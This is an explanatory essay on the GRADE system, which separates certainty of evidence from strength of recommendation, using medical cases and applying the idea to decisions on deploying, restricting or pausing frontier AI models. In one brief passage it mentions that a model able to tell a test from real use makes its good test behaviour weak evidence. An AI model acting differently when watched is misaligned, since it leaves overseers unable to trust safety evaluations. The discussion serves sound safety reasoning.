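# Separating evidence certainty from recommendation strength in AI deployment decisions

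## What does it mean to judge evidence and advice separately?

Medical guideline panels are groups of clinicians, researchers and sometimes patients who advise doctors on how to treat a condition. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the system they most widely use to rate research evidence and grade the advice they base on it. Under GRADE, a panel publishes two judgments. The certainty of the evidence is how sure one can be that the estimated effect of a treatment is close to the true effect. The strength of the recommendation is how sure the panel is that the good consequences of an action outweigh the bad ones.

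The quality of evidence and the strength of advice usually rise and fall together, but a panel can give tentative advice based on excellent evidence, or firm advice based on poor evidence. People deciding whether to release a powerful AI system must likewise judge how good the evidence of its safety is, then choose what to do. Weak evidence of safety does not by itself settle that choice.

### Origins and use

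The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with the grading systems then used in health care, according to its *What is GRADE?*. There were many such systems, and doctors could not easily tell what a given grade meant. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, objected in particular to systems that did not separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the advice. They also objected to listing expert opinion as a type of evidence, because all evidence needs experts to interpret it.

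By 2008, more than 25 organisations had adopted GRADE, including the World Health Organization, the American College of Physicians and the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research. According to the GRADE working group, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it.

The standard GRADE manual dates from 2013, and Cochrane expects an online successor, the GRADE Book, to replace it fully by the end of 2026. In 2025 the medical journal BMJ published a seven-part restatement called Core GRADE. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that two decades of separate papers had left users with badly organised and partly outdated guidance. Core GRADE is narrower than GRADE as a whole and concentrates on recommendations for the care of individual patients (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*).

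### Certainty of evidence

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) defines four levels of certainty by how far the truth may lie from the estimate. High certainty means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close but may be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is.

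A rating starts from the design of the studies. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from such trials starts at high. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people who did or did not take the treatment in ordinary life, and those two groups may differ in ways that nobody measured, a problem known as confounding. Observational evidence therefore starts at low, a rule that *Core GRADE 4* (2025) keeps. From that starting point a panel can lower the rating for five reasons:

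- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies may have distorted the results, as when the people who assess a patient's recovery know which treatment the patient had.
- Inconsistency: the studies give widely different answers and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those at stake in the decision, for instance bone density in place of fractures.
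- Imprecision: the plausible range around the estimate is so wide that a panel would advise one thing at one end of it and something else at the other.
- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished.

Publication bias can be large. Schünemann and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 38 trials the agency considered positive, 37 were published, compared with only 14 of the 36 it considered negative. Each of the five flaws can lower the certainty of a body of evidence by one or two levels, except that the Handbook advises lowering it by no more than one level for publication bias, because it is hard to establish.

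Three things can raise a rating, in practice only for observational studies:

- The effect is large: the treatment or exposure more than doubles or halves a risk (one level), or changes it more than fivefold (up to two levels).
- There is a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the exposure goes with more of the effect, as when bleeding becomes more common at higher levels of a blood thinner.
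- Any remaining confounding would have pushed the result the other way, as in studies that found less HIV among condom users even though condom users tended to have more partners.

Applying GRADE requires judgment, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. GRADE's developers claim only that the system makes raters state and explain each judgment, so a critic can see where they disagree.

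Panels rate the evidence for each outcome separately, then give the whole body of evidence the lowest rating among the outcomes they consider critical. The Handbook's example is a preventive course of antibiotics for intensive-care patients on ventilators. Good trials show that it reduces infections and probably deaths, but the evidence on whether it increases antibiotic resistance is much weaker. The overall certainty is therefore low if the panel considers resistance critical to the decision, and high if it considers resistance important but not critical.

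Certainty and probability are different, though easily confused. A forecaster may put the chance of rain at 70% after studying good satellite data or on a hunch, but the forecast based on data is more certain. The working group currently defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold or within a particular range. Suppose several trials all find a benefit, but some find a small one and others a large one. If even the small benefit would justify treatment, a panel may decide that the disagreement does not matter and leave the certainty rating unchanged.

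Under that definition, a guideline panel rates evidence as adequate or inadequate *for a particular recommendation*, so the decision already has some influence on the rating. The two judgments are therefore not fully independent, but they are separate in the sense that the panel makes and reports each one with its own reasons.

### Strength of recommendation

A recommendation has one of two directions, for or against, and one of two strengths, strong or conditional. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. Older papers call conditional recommendations "weak". Schünemann and colleagues mention that readers often took a weak recommendation to mean one based on weak evidence, which is the confusion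 GRADE's developers wanted to remove. Many panels now prefer "conditional".

The practical meaning of each grade depends on who is reading it. The following table condenses the Handbook's account.

| | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Most people in this situation would want the recommended action, and only a small proportion would not | A majority would want it, but many would not |
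| Clinicians | Most patients should receive it, and health services can use adherence as a measure of quality | Different choices suit different patients, and the doctor should take time to help each one decide |
| Policymakers | They can adopt it as policy in most situations | They need substantial debate with many of those affected, and policies will probably differ between regions |

BMJ Best Practice defines a strong recommendation slightly more strictly, as a choice that all or almost all people would make. The Handbook warns courts, insurers and review committees against treating any recommendation, even a strong one, as a dictate, because no guideline can account for every patient's circumstances.

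Two cases from Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues show why one grade cannot convey both the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation. In the first, a patient who has had a first blood clot in a deep vein, with no obvious cause, must decide after some months whether to keep taking the blood thinner warfarin. High-quality trials show that continuing prevents further clots but causes more bleeding. Patients weigh clots, bleeding and inconvenience differently, so the recommendation should be conditional despite the excellent evidence. In the second, a child with chickenpox needs something for fever. Only observational studies link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver. But paracetamol works about as well, so a panel can strongly recommend it over aspirin, since almost nothing is lost if the link turns out to be false.

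A single scale based on the certainty of the evidence would rank the warfarin advice above the chickenpox advice. A doctor who used that grade to decide how firmly to advise patients would then press warfarin on reluctant patients and treat the warning about aspirin as optional.

Cases like the chickenpox one are meant to be rare. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, and say that low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) identify five such circumstances in *GRADE guidelines*, including possible catastrophic harm.

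### Hormone replacement therapy in the 1990s

GRADE's developers repeatedly cite hormone replacement therapy as a case in which panels failed to make the distinction. The therapy gives women oestrogen, often with a second hormone, during or after the menopause. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced the risk of heart disease, while equally weak evidence suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer.

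For about a decade, medical organisations told clinicians to encourage postmenopausal women to take hormones. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues cite a 1992 guideline from the American College of Physicians. Andrews and colleagues say the recommendations of the period were presented as strong, or at least that doctors understood them that way. Many family doctors promoted the treatment enthusiastically.

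Results from randomised trials then became available. A trial of women who already had heart disease was published in 1998, and the main results of the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of healthy postmenopausal women, followed in 2002. Hormone therapy did not reduce the risk of heart disease and may even have raised it, and it did increase the risk of breast cancer. Andrews and colleagues caution that the heart disease finding holds at least for women well past the menopause, so the answer may differ for younger women.

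A GRADE panel rating the evidence in, say, 1995 would have started at low because the heart studies were observational. Their results were also inconsistent, which is a reason to go down another level. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues rate that evidence as very low, while Andrews and colleagues rate it as low. Both groups think a conditional recommendation was right, for the therapy or perhaps even against it. Given the same information, a woman who was not much troubled by risk might have taken the hormones, and a more cautious woman would have declined.

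One of the two weak findings turned out to be false and the other true, and a panel could not have known in advance which was which from a "low" rating. A low rating describes how much a finding can be relied on; it does not predict that the finding will fail. A doctor also could not have decided what to tell the woman from the rating alone. That required the second judgment, which in this case would have been to lay out both possibilities and let her choose.

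The story calls for some caution because the people who tell it designed the remedy and know how the trials came out. Their view that a formal rating would have tempered the advice is plausible, but nobody can test it. They do have more than one example, however. The FDA licensed two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. This evidence was indirect, and a later trial showed that the drugs made sudden death more likely. Experts have also erred in the other direction, with recommendations lagging about ten years behind good trials showing that clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack.

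### The choice about an AI system

In AI, the counterpart of the treatment is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Before and after release, its developer and sometimes outside testers run safety evaluations. These test what the model can do, such as whether it can give real help to someone building a weapon, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives the people it works for. Developers also add safeguards to lower the risk of a system in use, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who has access, and monitoring for misuse. A safety case brings the results together as evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and railways long before anyone wrote one for an AI model.

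The people in charge can then deploy the model, restrict it or pause. Restricting it means offering it to fewer users, with fewer functions or behind stronger safeguards. Pausing means holding it back or withdrawing it until they know more. In medicine, a conditional recommendation leaves the final decision to the patient. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm would have no such choice, so the policymakers' row of the table fits this decision better than the patients' row.

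### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

Evidence for safety can fail by being rebutted or undercut. These standard terms come from the American philosopher John Pollock. Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads half full, but the driver puts a dipstick into the tank and it comes out dry. The dry dipstick is rebutting evidence, because it gives her a reason to believe the tank is not half full. Suppose instead that a mechanic tells her the needle has been stuck at half for weeks. This is undercutting evidence, because it removes her reason to trust the gauge but gives her no reason to think the tank isn't half full.

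What she should do next is a separate question. In a town with plenty of filling stations, she can reasonably drive on for a while. At the edge of a desert, she should fill the tank first, even though she knows no more about how much fuel she has than she did in town.

GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating mostly undercut a finding rather than rebut it. In the hormone case, women who took hormones may have been healthier to begin with. That possibility undercut the finding on heart disease without showing that hormones were useless. Randomised trials later rebutted the finding. Inconsistency is a mixed case, because a conflicting study both weakens trust in the first result and is some evidence against it.

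An AI evaluation can become weaker evidence in the same way. If testers learn that a model can often tell a test from real use, they have much less reason to rely on its good behaviour in the test, but they have not learned that it behaves badly elsewhere.

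## How does a panel get from evidence to a recommendation?

A systematic review summarises the studies on a question. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) notes in *Evidence to decision and making recommendations* that such reviews contain no recommendations and that guideline panels must weigh many other factors. Panels that use GRADE do this in an Evidence-to-Decision framework, a table with one row for each criterion. In each row the panel records its judgment, the research behind it and any further considerations, such as an assumption it made because there were no studies.

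Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, explain why the working group built these tables. Decision makers sometimes overlooked important criteria, gave others too much weight or did not use the best evidence, and outsiders often could not tell how they had reached their conclusions. Each framework has three parts: the question, the assessment and the conclusions. In a companion article with the same title, Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016) illustrate all three with a scenario, drawn from a real trial, in which a national health system's panel considers a new blood thinner.

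### Framing the question

The patients in the scenario have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. They take warfarin, which lowers the risk of stroke but requires frequent blood tests. Dabigatran is a newer drug that patients take at a fixed dose. The RE-LY trial compared it with warfarin in 18,113 patients over a median of two years.

The panel asks whether patients with a moderate to high risk of stroke who already take warfarin should switch to dabigatran. It lists the outcomes that matter: death, stroke, major bleeding, heart attack and the burden of treatment. It specifies that the decision is for a well-resourced health system. It also singles out patients whose blood tests show that warfarin is controlling their clotting well, because they do better on warfarin than other patients and so have less to gain from a new drug.

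Panel members also declare conflicts of interest for each question, because someone may have a stake in one drug but not another. Depending on the conflict, a member may only need to declare it or may have to leave the discussion.

### Judging each criterion

A panel deciding for a population works through twelve criteria, starting with the priority of the problem. It is more likely to recommend a remedy for a fatal or disabling condition than for a brief and minor one.

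The panel next considers how large the good and bad effects are. For every 1,000 patients over two years, those on dabigatran had about 11 fewer strokes or clots elsewhere in the body, 8 fewer deaths and 4 fewer major bleeds than those on warfarin, but 4 more heart attacks. Some of these differences are uncertain. The plausible range for deaths runs from 17 fewer to 1 more. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) describes two ways for panels to set the boundaries between trivial, small, moderate and large effects. They can calculate the boundaries from the value people place on each outcome, or survey the decision makers directly.

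Certainty of evidence is the fourth criterion. The evidence on strokes, deaths and bleeding is of moderate certainty, because patients and doctors in the warfarin group knew which drug they were using, which may have made dabigatran look better. The evidence on heart attacks has the same problem, and there were too few heart attacks for a precise estimate, so its certainty is low. Under GRADE, the lowest-rated critical outcome sets the overall rating. Alonso-Coello and colleagues, who designed the method, list heart attacks among the critical outcomes but rate the overall certainty as moderate, when by this rule it should have been low.

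The panel then considers how much people value each outcome and how much those values vary. Andrews and colleagues describe a study that asked people at risk of atrial fibrillation how many serious stomach or bowel bleeds they would tolerate to prevent strokes. Most would accept a 22% risk of bleeding to lower their risk of stroke by 8 percentage points, or almost three bleeds for each stroke prevented. A few would accept only a small risk of bleeding for the same benefit. Such disagreement is a reason to make a recommendation conditional.

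The sixth criterion is the balance of good and bad effects, which draws on the panel's judgements about effects, certainty and values. Values alone can decide the balance, and Andrews and colleagues give the example of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, for patients having surgery. Per 1,000 patients at typical risk, the drugs prevent about 15 heart attacks and cause about 5 strokes. Two panels could accept both figures and still disagree, because the drugs do net good only if a stroke is less than three times as bad as a heart attack. In the dabigatran case, the panel decides that the balance probably favours the new drug overall but is less clear for patients who are doing well on warfarin.

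Three criteria concern money: how much the treatment costs, how certain that figure is, and whether the benefit is worth it. One estimate for 66,000 patients put the extra cost of dabigatran at €30 million a year, or about €450 per patient. A Norwegian analysis measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. In 80% of its simulations, each additional quality-adjusted life year cost less than a suggested limit of €70,000. But dabigatran was not cost-effective for patients who were well controlled on warfarin.

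The last three criteria are equity, acceptability and feasibility. Dabigatran might improve equity by helping people who live far from a clinic that can do the blood tests, although the panel has no direct research on this. Restricting the drug to some patients would probably be unacceptable to other patients, some doctors and the manufacturer. Feasibility can affect the strength of the advice as well as its direction. A strong recommendation may be of little use to clinicians who cannot carry it out, but a panel addressing policymakers may make one to get them to remove the obstacle.

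A panel doesn't need to study every criterion in equal depth. One panel considered transplanting gut bacteria from healthy donors into people with a dangerous, recurrent bowel infection. The benefit was so large and the side effects so slight that the panel could deal with the other criteria quickly.

### Drawing the conclusion

The framework contains no formula for combining the rows. Panel members discuss the rows until they agree, or they take a vote. They then publish the recommendation's direction and strength, with a justification that names the criteria that mattered most.

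In the dabigatran scenario, the panel makes a conditional recommendation to switch for patients whose warfarin is not working well even though they take it as prescribed. The recommendation is not strong because of the cost and doubts about the balance of effects, including the chance of rare but severe harm. For patients who are doing well on warfarin, the panel makes a conditional recommendation against switching. Switching would probably prevent few or no extra strokes in these patients, but the recommendation is conditional because some of them find warfarin such a burden that they might reasonably want to change.

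The strength of a recommendation depends on more than the certainty of the evidence. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergies, allows strong recommendations on moderate-certainty evidence when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and the test is feasible and acceptable. The patient's starting risk also matters. Alonso-Coello and colleagues strongly recommend blood thinners such as warfarin over aspirin for people with atrial fibrillation and a high risk of stroke. For people at moderate risk, Andrews and colleagues would make the same recommendation conditional, because there are fewer strokes to prevent and the extra bleeding nearly cancels the benefit.

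In its conclusions, the panel can also plan how to ensure that only the intended patients get dabigatran, and prepare answers to the objections it expects. It can list what the health system should monitor, in this case costs, side effects and whether doctors follow the advice, and what research would resolve the remaining doubts. The case for evaluating a treatment once it is in use is stronger when the evidence is less certain.

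Guideline developers' main complaint is that the frameworks are complicated and take extra resources to prepare. Alonso-Coello and colleagues reply that the judgments themselves are complicated. They also report uniformly positive feedback from workshops and panels, though they designed the frameworks and so are not neutral judges of that feedback. Critics can use the published table to identify the exact row they disagree with.

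### Core GRADE's two tiers

*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, June 2025) sorts most of these criteria into two tiers. The primary tier covers the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. The secondary tier covers costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity, which matter most when a panel decides for a population. The emphasis has changed since 2013, when Andrews and colleagues listed resource use as one of four main factors, although they let panels omit it.

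Guyatt and colleagues also have panels start with values. A panel first chooses the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important, before weighing anything. Suppose patients would take a daily pill only if it prevented at least 5 strokes per 1,000 people. A drug that prevents 2 then falls short, no matter how good its trials are. The panel must also write down the values behind its recommendation, so that patients with different priorities can see that the advice may not suit them.

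Core GRADE keeps the rule that low certainty leads to conditional advice except in special circumstances. Part of the reason, according to Andrews and colleagues, is that the less certain the effects are, the more the choice depends on the person making it. They give the example of steroids for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The evidence that steroids help is weak, but the evidence of side effects is strong. A hopeful patient may want to try them, a cautious one will probably refuse, and both choices are reasonable.

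High-certainty evidence does not guarantee a strong recommendation. A panel may be sure of a treatment's effects but unsure whether patients are better off with it, as with warfarin after a first blood clot.

### Certainty about the net effect

Alper, Oettgen and colleagues (2019), in *Defining certainty of net benefit*, propose rating certainty about that last question directly. They define the certainty of net benefit as how sure one can be that the good health effects of an action, taken together, outweigh the bad ones. In their example, a cancer treatment certainly prolongs life and is certainly very toxic. The estimate of each effect deserves a high certainty rating, but it may still be unclear whether the treatment does more good than harm.

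Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the outcomes and avoid counting anything twice. Deaths from heart disease, for example, are already part of deaths from all causes.
2. Decide how important each outcome is compared with one reference outcome.
3. Multiply each effect by its importance and add up the results to get the net effect, with a range around it.
4. See whether that range crosses zero, the point where good and harm cancel out.
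5. Check the other reasons for doubt, such as bias, for each outcome that could change the answer.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible weights, since patients differ.

Because of the fifth step, overall certainty can be high even when the evidence on one outcome is weak. A poorly studied side effect lowers the overall rating only if a plausible error in its estimated size could change the conclusion about the net effect.

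Alper and colleagues suggest that panels might make strong recommendations *for* an action only when net benefit is highly certain, but make strong recommendations *against* one when net harm is only moderately certain. They base this difference on the medical principle "first, do no harm". This is a value judgment that panels could reject, and it favours inaction even where inaction also causes harm. Their paper is a proposal for discussion, not official GRADE guidance, and when it was published nobody had tested whether panels could use the method or readers would understand it. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, already used the term "certainty of net benefit" in much the same sense.

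### An invented example: strokes against bleeds

The drug in this example is invented, but the relative weight given to strokes and bleeds comes from real guidelines. For its guidelines on drugs that prevent clots, a panel of the American College of Chest Physicians assumed that typical patients would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. Andrews and colleagues cite this as a model of how explicit a panel can be about its assumptions.

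Suppose the invented drug prevents 10 strokes and causes 15 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients. If one stroke counts as much as three serious bleeds, preventing 10 strokes is worth as much as preventing 30 bleeds. Subtracting the 15 bleeds the drug causes leaves a net benefit equal to preventing 15 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients.

Now suppose the trials are consistent with anywhere from 2 to 18 prevented strokes. The net effect then ranges from 2 × 3 − 15 = −9, a net harm, to 18 × 3 − 15 = +39, a net benefit. The drug breaks even at 5 prevented strokes, which is inside the range. The panel can therefore be sure that the drug prevents some strokes but not that it prevents enough to outweigh the harm, so the recommendation should be conditional.

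Alper and colleagues would call this a likely net benefit, with moderate certainty on precision alone, because the central estimate, a gain of 15, is larger than the possible loss of 9. Moderate certainty falls short of the high certainty they suggest for a strong recommendation in favour.

Two more invented drugs show how the certainty of the net effect can differ from the certainty of its parts.

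| Drug | Strokes prevented per 1,000 | Serious bleeds caused per 1,000 | Net gain in bleed-equivalents | Does it do more good than harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the drug above) | 10 (range 2 to 18) | 15 | +15 (range −9 to +39) | Probably |
| B | 10 (range 2 to 18) | 3 | +27 (range +3 to +51) | Yes, across the whole range |
| C | 5 (range 4 to 6) | 15 | 0 (range −3 to +3) | Good and harm roughly cancel |

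The evidence on strokes is equally imprecise for drugs A and B, but B causes so few bleeds that the imprecision does not matter. The evidence on strokes is much more precise for drug C, but the panel still cannot tell whether patients benefit from it.

So far the number of bleeds has been fixed. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the panel should not simply pair the worst figure for strokes with the worst figure for bleeds, because the two are unlikely to occur together. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, their sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For drug A, the uncertainty is 8 strokes either way, worth 24 bleeds, and 5 bleeds either way. The combined uncertainty is √(24² + 5²), or about 24.5 bleeds, so the net effect runs from −9.5 to +39.5, almost the same range as before. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the stroke estimate, so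 another study of bleeding would do little to strengthen the recommendation.

The weight of three also needs testing. Researchers can score states of health from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. In illustrative figures from Alonso-Coello and colleagues, a severe stroke lowers the score by 0.90, a minor stroke by 0.25 and a serious bleed by 0.10. A severe stroke is therefore as bad as nine bleeds, and a minor one as bad as two and a half. If all the strokes that drug A prevents were severe, its net effect would range from +3 to +147, and a strong recommendation might be reasonable. If all were minor, the range would be −10 to +30. A patient who dreaded a bleed as much as a stroke would refuse the drug even on the central estimate, because it causes 15 bleeds and prevents only 10 strokes.

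### Deciding for one patient or for a population

A patient mainly wants to know what a treatment would do for her and what she would pay. A health service must also consider the total bill, what else the money could buy and who would be left out. The same evidence can therefore lead to different advice. Alonso-Coello and colleagues suggest that a panel deciding for a population might restrict the newer blood thinners because they cost a lot and add little for people already doing well on warfarin. A panel advising individual patients with good insurance might recommend them because they are easier to take.

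The organisation's role usually determines the perspective. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has to consider the health budget, so it takes the population's perspective, while a professional society may speak to individual patients and their doctors. Budgets also differ between countries. Andrews and colleagues note that a year's supply of an expensive drug might cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States and twenty nurses' salaries in China.

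Some outcomes appear only across a population. A panel assessing an influenza drug may place great value on slowing the spread of the disease, which matters less to the person taking the drug. Protecting some people can also increase the danger to others. *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines* (Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in guidelines on controlling the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Some modelling studies suggested that a measure that protects too few people may help them at the expense of the majority. The guideline's developers found it hard to reconcile those models with the randomised trials when using an Evidence-to-Decision framework.

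Choosing panel members also becomes harder. A Czech panel on one-day surgery began with only surgeons and specialists in research methods, and at first resisted adding patients and other professions. After framing its questions, it realised that safety after discharge also depended on social workers and home care, so it needed representatives from both.

Conditional advice on drug A would still be workable, because a health service could offer the drug and let each patient decide. Many public health measures don't allow that choice. Hilton Boon and colleagues focus on measures that affect whole populations, such as minimum alcohol prices, limits on trans fats and clean water systems. A panel judging one of these has to choose a single set of weights for everyone, including people who would weigh the outcomes differently.

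## When may a strong recommendation rest on weak evidence?

If a panel is unsure how much a treatment helps or harms, it can seldom be confident that the treatment does more good than harm. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives this as a further reason why weak evidence usually leads to conditional advice. A strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence is called discordant. Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which a panel may reasonably make one. In this table, "low" includes very low.

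| Situation | Certainty about benefit | Certainty about harm | Strong recommendation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-threatening illness | Low | Any | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Low | High | Against the intervention | Whole-body scans to look for cancer |
| Apparent equivalence, one option clearly less harmful | Low | High | For the less harmful option | Antibiotics for a stomach lymphoma |
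| Established equivalence, one option possibly harmful | High | Low | Against the suspect option | Certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy |
| Possible catastrophic harm | High, for a modest benefit | Low | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

### The five situations in practice

A panel strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for patients in hospital with H5N1 avian influenza, even though it rated the evidence very low. The evidence consisted of small case series, preclinical research and good studies of seasonal influenza, a different disease. The panel made a strong recommendation partly because avian influenza was so severe. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline software, attributes the advice to the World Health Organization and adds that patients had no effective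 alternative.

When an illness is life-threatening, weak evidence of benefit may justify a strong recommendation even if the treatment is known to be harmful. One example is disseminated blastomycosis, a fungal infection that has spread through the body. Good evidence shows that the drug amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative, itraconazole, and weak evidence suggests that it saves more lives. Andrews and colleagues argue that virtually all patients close to death would choose amphotericin, so a panel could strongly recommend it.

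Whole-body scans of healthy people might find some cancers early, but nobody knows whether the benefit is large enough to matter. The scans certainly use scarce resources and produce false alarms, which cause anxiety and sometimes lead to invasive tests. A panel can therefore recommend strongly against them.

Uncertain benefit and certain harm do not always justify such firm advice. Andrews and colleagues treat steroids for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease discussed earlier, as a choice on which patients can reasonably differ. MAGICapp uses the same disease to illustrate a strong recommendation against treatment with a steroid plus azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and describes the harm from that combination as substantial. So a panel has to judge how large the harm is as well as how certain it is.

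In the lymphoma example, some people infected with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* develop a slow-growing cancer of the immune system in the stomach lining. When the cancer is at an early stage, antibiotics that clear the infection produce a complete response in 50 to 80% of patients. Weak evidence suggests that radiotherapy and stomach surgery do about as well, but both clearly cause more harm. Patients who do not respond fully to antibiotics can still have radiotherapy or surgery later.

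Good evidence shows that several drugs control high blood pressure equally well in women who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy. Weak evidence suggests that two types, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, do more harm than the others. Panels have strongly recommended labetalol and nifedipine instead, because a woman loses nothing by avoiding the suspect drugs. The same reasoning underlies the advice to give paracetamol instead of aspirin to a child with chickenpox.

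Testosterone is different because men who have symptoms caused by low testosterone production give up a benefit if they avoid treatment. Good evidence shows that it improves their quality of life and measures of bone and muscle strength. Only weak evidence links treatment to prostate cancer, but a panel of endocrinologists strongly recommended against it for men who have the disease. The panel gave the same advice for men awaiting investigation of a prostate lump or a raised level of PSA, a blood protein that can be a sign of prostate cancer.

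Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, list five situations in which a strong recommendation may rest on weak evidence, two for an action (life-threatening illness and apparent equivalence) and three against one. The count depends partly on wording, since strong advice to start with antibiotics is also strong advice not to start with radiotherapy. Sorting the situations by which option is safer is perhaps more useful. A panel may strongly recommend the more dangerous option on weak evidence of benefit only when the illness is life-threatening. In the other four situations, it recommends the option that appears less harmful.

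### Two versions of the catastrophic-harm exception

The 2013 table by Andrews and colleagues requires high-quality evidence of a modest benefit and low or very low quality evidence of a possible catastrophe. Their text also accepts moderate certainty about the benefit. Schünemann and colleagues repeat the table's wording in the GRADE Handbook.

The MAGICapp page, last modified in January 2025, includes a later table supplied by Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers. In this table, certainty about the benefit is "immaterial" and can range from very low to high. The size of the benefit, previously modest, is now "variable". The heading still refers to catastrophic harm, but the description requires only "potential important harm".

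Some papers word this exception differently. Chong and colleagues accept low to high certainty about the benefit but still require the benefit to be modest. They could not match any recommendation in eight Irish national guidelines to the exception. Hilton Boon and colleagues list the potential for catastrophic harm as a ground for a strong recommendation in public health and set no condition on benefit.

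There is a good argument for the wider version. The 2013 wording let a panel recommend strongly against a dangerous drug with a proven modest benefit, but did not let it use this exception against an equally dangerous drug with no proven benefit. It seems odd to protect a drug because the evidence for it is poor. The wider version removes this anomaly and lets a panel advise strongly against something when it knows little about either the benefit or the harm. A panel could also be in that position with a newly trained AI model whose benefits nobody has yet measured.

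But the old condition had a purpose. A panel with good evidence of a modest benefit knows roughly what patients lose if they refuse the treatment, whereas with poor evidence the true benefit could be much larger or much smaller than the estimate. I don't think high certainty is strictly necessary, but the panel does need a reason to think that the benefit cannot be very large, which Guyatt's table does not require.

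The wider version also creates a possible conflict. A new drug for a fatal disease might have weak evidence that it saves lives and weak evidence that it causes fatal liver failure. Under Guyatt's table, the uncertain chance of saving lives could support a strong recommendation for the drug, and the uncertain risk of liver failure could support a strong recommendation against it. The only safeguard is that in a life-threatening illness the adverse effects must not be "prohibitive", which the table does not define. The 2013 table avoided this conflict because one exception required low certainty about the benefit and the other required high certainty.

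### Low regret if the panel is wrong

Andrews and colleagues justify strong recommendations in all five situations on the single ground that the panel would have little regret if later evidence showed its advice was misguided. In decision theory, regret is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best available action would have, whether or not anyone feels sorry.

This rationale works well for avoiding ACE inhibitors in pregnancy. If they turn out to be harmless, the women who avoided them will have lost nothing, because the other drugs worked equally well. It also works for stomach lymphoma, where patients can change treatment, and for oseltamivir, where being wrong means taking an unnecessary course of medicine.

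It works less well for whole-body scans. If later trials showed that scanning saved many lives, some people who had followed the advice against scanning would have died unnecessarily, and the regret would be large. A panel could still defend its advice by arguing that such a result is unlikely, but that argument relies on probability as well as regret.

Andrews and colleagues do not say how low the regret must be. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* offers one way to set a limit. It defines acceptable regret as the share of a treatment's benefit that a decision maker is willing to lose if withholding the treatment proves wrong. If a treatment would add two years of healthy life and the acceptable share is 10%, the limit is 0.2 years. The right share is a value judgment, but if a panel states its figure, others can challenge it.

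### The break-even probability

The trade-off in the catastrophic-harm situation can be written as a simple formula. Let B be the benefit of an action, L the loss if the feared harm occurs, and p the chance of that harm. If people get the benefit whether or not the harm follows, the expected net benefit is:

B − pL

The action does more good than harm on average when p is below B/L, the break-even probability.

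Suppose, using invented figures, that testosterone treatment gives a man with prostate cancer a benefit worth 0.5 quality-adjusted life years, but he loses 5 quality-adjusted life years if it makes his cancer spread. The treatment breaks even when the chance of spread is 0.5/5, or 10%. At a 2% chance, the expected net benefit is 0.5 − 0.02 × 5 = +0.4. At a 20% chance, it is 0.5 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.5.

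This calculation gives the direction of the advice for one set of values. The strength of the advice depends on whether almost everyone who understood the facts would make the same choice. Suppose some men value the benefit of testosterone at 0.25 years and others at 1 year. If the harm is a loss of 5 years, their break-even probabilities range from 5% to 20%. If the chance of harm is 10%, informed men will disagree, so the advice should be conditional.

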